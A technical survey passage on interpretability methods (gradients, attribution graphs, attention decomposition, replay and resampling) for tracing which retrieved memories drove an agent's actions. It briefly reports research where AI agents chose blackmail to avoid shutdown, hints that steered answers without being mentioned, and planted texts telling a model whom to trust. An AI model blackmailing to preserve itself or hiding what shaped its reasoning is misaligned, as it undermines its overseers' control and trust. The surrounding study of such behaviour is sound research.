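It also does poorly on the sanity checks. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), an image classifier's relevance maps still showed the shape of a bird after the weights in several blocks of its layers were randomized.

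### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a valid input that contains no objects, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the embedding of the token that marks the end of a text. That token is real, but a prompt with hundreds of them in place of a memory is still unlike anything an agent normally receives.

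The points between the baseline and the input are unnatural too, since a vector halfway between "refund" and zero does not correspond to a word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tests a discretised version of integrated gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path better suited to word embeddings.

A neutral memory of the same length is a better baseline for an agent. If the operator is explaining the probability of a refund and replaces A and B with invoice records while keeping C, the scores of A and B add up to the effect of replacing both, by completeness. That total is 0.70 if replacing them has the same effect as deleting them. The scores of single tokens mean less, because each depends on which word of the invoice record is in the same position.

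### Long histories and long actions

A backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing one vector per token at each of its 32 layers takes about 26 gigabytes for a history of 100,000 tokens, and ordinary software stores several. Recomputing them during the backward pass saves memory but takes longer. Attention times gradient also needs the attention weights, whose number grows with the square of the prompt's length. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds information about curvature to gradients. It can process a long context in windows, but two memories that work only in combination could be hard to detect if they fall in different windows.

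Computing gradients for a short prompt seldom takes long. In one example by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step. With three memories, 300 steps take far more computation than the eight runs that test every combination of memories directly, so integrated gradients makes more sense when there are many memories or when the operator needs scores for single words.

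The log-probability of an action with several tokens is a sum over those tokens, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for the whole action. Unlike averaging attention, this gives little weight to tokens with a probability near 1. In a choice between two tokens, the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the model wrote. For the same underlying sensitivity, the token that selects the refund tool, with a probability of 0.80, therefore counts 200 times as much as a bracket with a probability of 0.999.

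The operator can also score each token separately, as MIRAGE does, but every selected token then needs its own backward pass. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a table of scores between all pairs of tokens and averages the blocks that link one sentence to another. For a refund command, this averaging has the same drawback as averaging attention over the whole command. The difference between the two tools' scores, at the position where their names first differ, matches the operator's question more closely.

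## Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are an attempt to map the steps inside the model between a memory and the agent's command. A gradient can show that memory A pushed the agent towards a refund, but not how. The model may have copied the word "refund" from A, or A may have activated an intermediate concept, such as a satisfied customer, which then made the model more likely to call the refund tool.

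Anthropic introduced the current method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A neuron in the feed-forward step often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a map made of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for these neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are called features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a word's first letter.

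If $x^\ell$ is the vector at one position in layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

The first equation gives the features' activations. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second equation gives $\hat y^\ell$, an estimate of the feed-forward step's output computed from features in the same layer and all earlier layers. Training minimises the error in this estimate plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

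| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward steps produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that often predicts a different token can't be trusted to explain one particular refund, so the method needs a correction for each prompt.

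### Building the graph for one token

Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record the differences between the transcoder's estimates and the real feed-forward outputs, and add them back as error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

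The error nodes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to an approximation of a curve near one point, which can be exact at that point and wrong further away.

With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is then

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

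where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two, including routes through attention heads. The contributions flowing into a feature sum to its input before JumpReLU. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes, and a few candidate next tokens. The value at a candidate token is its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

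Suppose the operator builds a graph for the token that selects the refund tool. A feature for satisfied customers receives 3 from memory A, 2 from memory B and 1 from error nodes, so its activation is 6. It adds 3 to the refund token's logit, and the customer's message adds 1 directly. The feature therefore provides three quarters of the visible contribution to the refund, and half of the feature's input comes from A, so A's share of the influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. B's share is 0.25, the message's is 0.25, and the remaining 0.125 comes from error nodes and can't be traced further.

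In a real graph, software computes these shares over every route at once. If $N$ is the table of contributions, scaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1, the influence along routes of any length is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

This resembles attention rollout, but it follows computed contributions instead of attention weights. It shares one of rollout's weaknesses, because the scaling uses absolute values or discards negative contributions. If memory C counts against the refund, its influence score either looks like support or disappears, so the operator has to check the signs of the original edges.

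A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges with the least influence. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the model's behavior. In one example, strict pruning left 55 nodes and lighter pruning left 236.

They measure coverage with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the refund example, it is 0.875. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained. A graph they present as representative has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt are 0.37 and 0.78. Long routes are the hardest to account for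 because an error at any step breaks the route.

### From a memory to an action through intermediate concepts

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

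A similar graph for an agent could show what a memory contributed, not just that an attention head read from its position. For example, Hong and colleagues studied a household agent that tried to open the microwave, and attention scores did not show whether it did so because of a memory's misleading wording or out of habit. If the wording was the cause, a graph should have a strong route from it to the command, whereas the main routes for a habit should start elsewhere, such as at the word "microwave" in the task.

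It is uncertain whether a graph would be clear enough to settle this. Lindsey and colleagues had the rough impression that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were not a random sample of what an agent would see. They also warn that their published cases are successes, and that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes.

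Unusual text is one cause of failure. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude refused to write malware when the request had scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. An agent's prompt has a lot of text that may be unusual for a transcoder, such as order numbers, tool output and data formats, but nobody seems to have measured how well transcoders handle it.

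A graph also leaves out inactive features by default, so it can miss memories that work by suppressing features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. An investigator has to know about these inactive features to explain why the model answers. Similarly, a lesson never to issue a refund before checking the parcel might work by suppressing the features that favour refunds. The graph for the tracking command would then show little sign of the lesson, but comparing it with a graph for a prompt without the lesson could reveal which features the lesson suppressed.

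Finally, people have to interpret the features, and a plausible label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes even with addition, where they could check a feature's response to every pair of two-digit numbers. They judged from text examples that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it detected the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9. A label such as "satisfied customer" would be much harder to check.

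### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention makes the contributions additive, but it also removes a part of the computation that is central to memory. The graph shows what the heads carried from one position to another, but not why they read from the source position.

Ameisen and colleagues show the problem with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows a strong contribution from the earlier "Sally", which is already obvious from the text. The graph does not show how the model found the right name, which it did by attending to the name that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, Claude picks option B, and the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options. It does not explain how the model selected the option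 with 1945 in it.

An agent with several retrieved memories faces something like a multiple-choice question. A graph of the refund could show that content from A and B reached the command while little came from C. But the operator's complaint is that the agent passed over C even though it was relevant, and the graph takes that choice as given rather than explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues say that attention is probably the crux in many kinds of prompts, and that their graphs help little with these.

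The frozen attention weights can also hide nearly all of a memory's influence. In one graph, Claude completes an acronym for an invented organisation whose name begins with "National", and the graph shows that word having hardly any influence on the result. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends. A memory could do the same. Suppose memory D states that past cases with high ratings are the best guide, and this makes the heads attend more to A. The graph would attribute the refund to A and almost none of it to D, even though the agent might have used the tracking tool without D. This could also happen with the pairs of planted texts in the AttnTrace experiments, in which one text told the model to trust the source of the other.

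Redundant memories are a problem for attribution graphs too. A graph describes a single run with both A and B in the prompt, and it can correctly show that both contributed. It can't show that B alone would have been almost enough, because removing A would change the attention weights and might activate other features.

### Decomposing an attention score

Four months later, Anthropic researchers published a way to fill part of this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head gives a position before softmax. If the vectors at the reading position (the query side) and at the position it may read from (the key side) are sums of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

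$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $i$ indexes the query-side features, $j$ indexes the key-side features, and $u$ is a feature's direction. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

The head in the earlier refund example scored memory A at 1.10 and memory C at 0. A decomposition might look like this:

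| Query side | Key side | Memory A | Memory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a remedy | Satisfied customer | 0.90 | 0 |
| General bias | Rating | 0.40 | 0 |
| Parcel | Tracking | 0 | 0.70 |
| Choosing a remedy | Looking up information | 0 | −0.70 |
| Everything else | | −0.20 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.10 | 0 |

From these invented numbers, the operator would learn that the head did match C to the parcel in the customer's message, but gave more attention to another memory because the head's query already favored a remedy.

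Kamath and colleagues also calculate which heads are responsible for each edge in the graph. The contribution of head $h$, which they call its loading, is

$$a_s a_t\,(u_t^\top O_h V_h u_s)\,\alpha_h$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's, and $O_h V_h$ is the head's copying step. The difficulty is that an edge can pass through chains of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. To avoid this, they describe the model's vectors with a new set of features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The cost is that contributions through the feed-forward steps are no longer linear, and may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

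With this method, Kamath and colleagues explained the cases that the first graphs had missed. For Aunt Sally, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they suppressed the feature for such names at "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other names for aunts. For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer. Moving those features from option B to the other options changed the model's answer.

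The third case, in which Claude answers yes or no to the claim that a banana is yellow, is probably the most relevant to memory. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another that attends to it when the colour doesn't. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one stated. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones. An agent might use similar heads to check whether a remembered case fits the current one, but these experiments tested single statements of fact, not memories.

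The decomposition also has limits. It explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, so the operator would have to compare A with each of them. With about 100 active features at each of two positions, there are about 10,000 feature pairs for a single head. Many common models also adjust queries and keys according to their position, which requires an extended formula. In the multiple-choice case, error nodes hid how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

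Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. Kamath and colleagues name heads by what they do on one prompt, but expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining heads, which could help investigators avoid naming a head too narrowly.

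### Suppressing and swapping features

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test these hypotheses by changing features in the original model and observing the output.

In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas. The Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is better evidence than the suppression because the graph predicted the new answer. For the refund agent, an operator could replace the refund features that memory A activates with voucher features. If the agent then issued vouchers, this would support the route shown in the graph, much as editing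 the text of A would support a claim about the memory as a whole.

But the interventions do more than remove a feature. Ameisen and colleagues typically set it to the negative of its normal value, which pushes the model the other way. They usually change a group of features together, and they try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also keep attention frozen, so the test can't detect influence that works by redirecting attention. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement between the graph and the model's internal activity is automatic, because their procedure holds the earlier layers at values that follow the graph. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence because these don't have that problem.

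One of their cases shows that intervening on features can change a model's answer even when the graph shows only a weak route from them to that answer. The model was trained to indulge certain biases, one of which was to add chocolate to recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". The graph showed a weak route from the features for these biases and stronger routes from ordinary cooking features, yet pushing the bias features negative changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak route can determine the answer when two outputs are nearly tied. But because the features were pushed below zero rather than set to zero, the test doesn't establish that the answer would have changed without them.

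In broader tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects became especially unreliable. So the graphs are better at identifying which features matter than at predicting how much the refund's probability would fall.

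The cross-layer design can add another discrepancy between the graph and the original model. When an analogy about Copenhagen was traced using a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated features into features in early layers. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but if the features do reinforce each other in the original model, the graph is wrong about how the model reached its answer.

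### Long prompts and long actions

Most published examples are a sentence or two long. If every token activates 235 features, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a prompt of 20,000 tokens activates 4.7 million. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, skips any prompt longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph, even for Gemma-2-2B-IT, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Three short memories and a customer's message could exceed 550 characters before the agent takes its first step.

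Sorting the features is also slow, and in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found no automated method that could replace grouping them by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a language model to group features based on their descriptions. The model recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text and had a model flag the interesting ones. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped features by their effects, then generated and scored a description of each group. They found groups in Llama 3.1 8B that were responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets harmful advice out of the model, and could use those groups to steer the model. Neither result shows that automatic labels are reliable for an agent's prompt, where the intermediate concepts aren't known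 in advance.

A second limit is that each graph explains the choice of only one token. As with gradients, an operator would naturally pick the token where the two tools' names first differ, but the model may have selected the refund earlier. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the final word "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing them changed the ending only when done at that line break. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. They also report that models often store information at line breaks and full stops. An operator who starts from the tool's name may therefore reach a line break first and have to trace further back to a memory.

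*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) handles longer text by tracing selected tokens and combining the results into a graph for each sentence. The graphs in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* have the same name but link tokens to each other, so they contain no features from inside the model.

### Retrieved passages and agents

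The closest work to memory so far applies attribution graphs to retrieved documents. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3 8B answer questions that require facts from several passages. For each of three question sets, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, using another model to judge correctness. They used transcoders and frozen attention, then summed the contributions of all features at each token to get edges between tokens.

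The graphs for correct answers had longer routes, more connections between tokens, and influence spread more evenly across tokens. They also relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences. When some passages were relevant and others distracting, the graphs for wrong answers tended to show the retrieved text dominating and the question having less lasting influence. Guo and colleagues report that strengthening the question's influence inside the model reduced errors.

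That intervention supports their account of the failures, but the comparison of graph shapes is weaker evidence. The correct and incorrect answers were to different questions, so easier questions could explain both the better answers and the more connected graphs. The shape also doesn't identify which passage was responsible. Adding up features by token makes the graphs manageable, but it discards the intermediate concepts that distinguish a graph from a table of gradient scores. An operator applying this to the refund agent would want to keep the features and sum the influence that starts in each memory.

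As of October 2026, no published study appears to build feature-based attribution graphs for an agent's tool calls or the memories it retrieves. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan et al., 2026), nobody has yet precisely demonstrated a complete causal path from one representation to complex behavior in a language model. Tools to attempt this on open-weight models exist. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) introduced a library for building the graphs, and an overview on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore them, reports that several organisations have replicated the method. An operator with a commercial agent can't use these tools on the agent's own model, because the tools require the model's internal values and a transcoder trained for it.

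Recent studies of agents mostly examine what the agent writes and does rather than its internal signals. *TRACE* (2026) has a language model read the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and trace a bad response back to the earliest step that explains it. The method relies mainly on the agent's own mentions of its sources, so it can find plausible causes but can't confirm them.

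*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor first states which question about an action to answer. One action can raise several questions, such as which policy led the agent to choose a tool and where it found the reservation number it entered, and a single ranking of causes would mix the answers. For the same reason, the token that selects the refund tool and the tokens that copy the order number need separate attribution graphs. Memory A might have a large influence in the first graph and none in the second.

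## Influence that passes through the agent's own reasoning

So far, the refund agent has issued its command without writing anything first. Many agents write reasoning before they act, and the model reads this text when it chooses the action. Suppose the agent reads memories A, B and C, writes "Customers with late parcels were happiest after a refund, so I should refund this order", and then issues the refund. The written reasoning now contains nearly everything the model needs for the command.

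Attention and gradients measured at the command will mostly point to the thought, so A and B can look unused. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that this is a general problem with attribution tools, which tend to credit a model's intermediate thoughts rather than the original input.

For gradients, the cause is partly mechanical. A gradient can flow from the command back through the vectors at the thought's positions, which may hold information copied from A. But it can't flow through the choice of the thought's words, because the software sampled those words at random and the gradient calculation treats them as fixed. If A's only influence was to make the agent write "refund" instead of "track", the gradient doesn't reflect that influence.

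### Direct and total effects

Suppose the operator varies the memories and the thought separately and gets these results:

| Memories in the prompt | Thought before the command | Probability of the refund |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | The recorded one | 0.80 |
| C | The recorded one | 0.78 |
| C | Written anew | 0.10 |
| A, B and C | One written with only C in the prompt | 0.30 |

The direct effect of A and B is the change when the operator removes them and keeps the recorded thought, which is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. Their total effect is the change when the agent also writes its thought anew, which is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. In symbols, with $m'$ for the memories without A and B and $r$ for the recorded thought,

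$$\mathrm{Direct} = P(a \mid m, r) - P(a \mid m', r)$$

$$\mathrm{Total} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim m}\,P(a \mid m, r) - \mathbb{E}_{r' \sim m'}\,P(a \mid m', r')$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the thoughts that the agent might write with those memories in its prompt. The example assumes that this average is also 0.80 when all three memories are present.

The total effect predicts what the agent would have done if the retriever had never returned A and B. The direct effect shows only whether the command still depended on A and B once the agent had written its thought, so an operator who measured it alone could wrongly conclude that deleting A and B would make no difference.

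The distinction comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a direct effect from an indirect one that passes through an intermediate step. Researchers also apply this analysis to components inside a model, as *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) explains. In the refund case, the indirect effect is 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68, the difference the thought makes when A and B are absent.

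This split depends on which thought the operator keeps. If the operator keeps a thought the agent wrote without A and B, restoring the two memories raises the probability of a refund from 0.10 to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. The memories have more direct influence here because the thought hasn't already determined the action. Anyone who reports a direct effect should therefore state which thought they kept.

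Either the direct or the indirect effect can be larger. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated both for hints planted in test questions. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for hints made of black squares. For Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had a consistently negative indirect effect, which means the model's written reasoning reduced the hint's influence. In such cases, the direct effect alone overstates the total effect.

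### Recorded and regenerated replay

To measure the direct effect, the operator keeps everything the agent wrote, changes the memories, and scores the command again. This recorded replay has no sampling noise, but it requires access to the agent's reasoning. A leave-one-out test that keeps the reasoning in place is a recorded replay, so it can give a memory a score near zero even if no other memory duplicates it.

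In a task with several steps, a recorded replay also keeps the earlier actions and tool results unchanged. If memory A made the agent look up the refund limit at step 2, the limit is still in the prompt at step 5 even after the operator removes A.

A recorded replay can reveal some of the missing influence if the operator scores the thought and the command together:

$$\log P(r, a \mid m) = \log P(r \mid m) + \log P(a \mid m, r)$$

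Without A and B, the first term might fall by 12 and the second by only 0.025. The fall of 12 shows that the memories made the recorded wording of this thought much more likely, but it doesn't show that they changed the action, because without them the agent might have reached the same conclusion in different words.

A regenerated replay measures the memories' total effect by removing them and letting the agent write everything again. Because sampling is noisy, the operator needs repeated samples both with and without the memories. With an open-weight model, averaging the probability of the refund over the sampled thoughts gives a less noisy estimate than counting refunds.

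Regenerated runs also diverge from the recorded run. If each step has a 5% chance of diverging, only 36% of reruns still match the recording after 20 steps. After that point, a rerun that has diverged gets different tool results, and the customer's recorded replies may no longer make sense. An operator then needs a simulated customer and a database that can be restored to its earlier state.

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) encountered this drift when they had two open-weight models rewrite every agent turn in recorded conversations while the users' messages stayed the same. Of the 493 statements they wanted to explain in conversations averaging 17 turns, they could score 291 with one model and 242 with the other. In a set averaging 27 turns, they could score only 398 and 319 of 3,099. Much of this loss may come from the change of model, since the original agent in the longer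 set was GPT-4.1. But an experiment that requires new runs to follow the old one may leave few usable cases, and those may not be typical.

Splitting the run partway, as in the experiment on saved notes, limits the drift. Repeating the split at different steps also helps locate the influence. If removing A changes the action when regeneration starts at step 1 but not when it starts at step 3, A probably acted through something the agent wrote or did between those steps.

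### Chaining scores through the reasoning

Another approach is to follow the influence backwards by scoring what influenced the command, then what influenced the thought, and combining the two sets of scores. Suppose an attribution method gives these shares:

| | Thought | A | B | C | Customer's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the command | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Influence on the thought | – | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

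Memory A's combined score is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.425, and B's is 0.335. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* extends this calculation to any number of sentences. It adds up all routes with the same formula as Anthropic's attribution graphs, but links pieces of text instead of features. The method assumes that influence adds up linearly and sets negative scores to zero, which hides any evidence against the refund.

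The paper tested chaining with five attribution methods and four models on maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences. It measured coverage, meaning how many of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. Chaining did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. When the direct scores came from replacing sentences and measuring the fall in log-probability, chaining raised coverage on Llama 3 8B from 0.262 to 0.437. With integrated gradients on the same model, coverage fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151.

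Chaining matters more in long conversations, where an agent repeatedly restates what it has learned. In one example from Tang and colleagues, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Direct scoring ranked the previous turn highest, but that turn only confirmed the cancellation. Their method, Tokengeist, scores each influential turn against the text before it and repeats this until it reaches a user's message or the standing instructions. Here it traced the claim to the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record the agent had looked up.

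Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 statements, using annotated graphs of where each piece of information came from. In the longer conversations, chaining raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over two attention methods and four models. They attribute direct scoring's poor results mainly to the number of links between a source and the statement, but distance in turns seems to matter about as much. In the shorter conversations, direct attention found 65.0% of sources that were one link and at most four turns away. This fell to 29.9% for sources two or three links away over the same distance, and to 31.8% for sources one link but ten or more turns away.

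These results are better evidence of where information came from than of what caused an action. Language models wrote the annotated graphs, and Tang and colleagues note that agreement with them doesn't measure a model's internal causes. Their controls support this caution. When they replaced attention with text similarity, which uses no signal from inside a model, chaining still found 76.5% of the sources in the longer conversations, though it was much worse at reconstructing the links between turns. Scoring each link with ContextCite, which measures the effect of removing text, was about as accurate as using attention on the shorter conversations, but each statement took far longer to process.

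An operator who applies Tokengeist to memories also has to decide where to stop tracing. If the agent retrieves memory A through a tool, the method treats A as a tool result and moves on to whatever prompted the search. This explains why the agent searched for a memory, but not where the lesson in A came from.

Newer methods try to trace long responses with less computation. Pan and colleagues report that their method, FlashTrace, is more than 130 times faster than earlier ones. They also report that even one extra step back through the reasoning makes its scores more faithful. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, argues that a few steps are not enough and adds up the influence along all direct and indirect routes.

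*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) compares two runs with the same response, one with the original prompt and one with the chosen tokens masked. For each operation inside the model, it uses the slope of the line between the operation's values in the two runs, rather than the gradient at a single point. In the earlier saturation example, $f = \min(1, a+b)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $a+b$ rises from 0 to 2, so the slope is 0.5 and memories A and B each score 0.5. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability.

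On four tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 87.75% of the relevant text on average, compared with 76.57% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace also did better in most of the deletion tests, in which Liang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how quickly the original response became less likely. FlashTrace did better when the model had to retrieve eight separate items.

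Those deletion tests replay a recorded run, so they can't show whether the model would have reasoned to a different answer. They also score the reasoning and the answer together, so a memory that affects only the wording of a long piece of reasoning could outrank one that determines a short command. An operator can have DeltaTrace explain the command alone, but then its scores divide up only the direct effect on the command.

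### Resampling and suppressing single sentences

A chained score still depends on an estimate for each link. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested links directly on DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, using 20 solutions to difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences each.

To find a sentence's total effect on the answer, they returned to the point just before it and had the model continue 100 times. They kept only the continuations that began with a sentence $T$ whose meaning differed from that of the original sentence $S$, and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept $S$:

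$$\mathrm{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations seemed most important, because a plan has little effect on the answer until the model has carried it out. For the same reason, an operator who forces an early action could miss a memory that influenced the agent's plan.

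To measure direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence without changing the text, and recorded how the token probabilities in later sentences changed. These changes had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. A weak correlation is unsurprising because the two methods measure different effects, but it means neither can replace the other. They also identified attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads did no better, correlating at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences.

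Resampling a thought leaves the memories in the prompt, so it tests only the link from thought to action. To test the link from memory to thought, the operator can remove memories A and B and count how often the agent still writes a thought in favour of a refund. If the agent nearly always writes such a thought with A and B but does so only about one time in ten without them, that difference would account for most of their total effect of 0.70.

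Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that models often restate a removed idea later in their reasoning, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. They tested four models in a scenario where an AI agent can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Removing sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. This supports the earlier caution about an agent's account of its own behavior.

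Replacing a thought by hand is less reliable than resampling it. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, most had an effect close to zero. The effects were much larger when the model itself had generated sentences with the same intended meaning at that point.

The opposite problem is a memory that influences the reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer, and for each question they picked a solution that reached the answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first part of each solution in a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the solution 100 times.

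The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted part got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudged many small decisions. But they had selected solutions that ended in the hinted answer, and any such solution would tend to lead the model to that answer, even if no hint had influenced the solution. Solutions that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison.

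For the refund agent, the same test would place the recorded thought in a prompt with only memory C, as in the second row of the first table. Cutting a longer thought at several places would show how the influence builds up. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) cuts reasoning every four sentences and records where the misleading answer's probability first reaches one half.

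### Memories written from older memories

Influence can also pass through text that the agent wrote weeks earlier. Suppose a model condensed A and B into memory L, "refunds work well for delivery complaints", and the software then deleted both. An agent that retrieves L may issue a refund because of A, although A is no longer in the prompt or the store. Attention weights and gradients at the command can at most be used to trace the refund to L.

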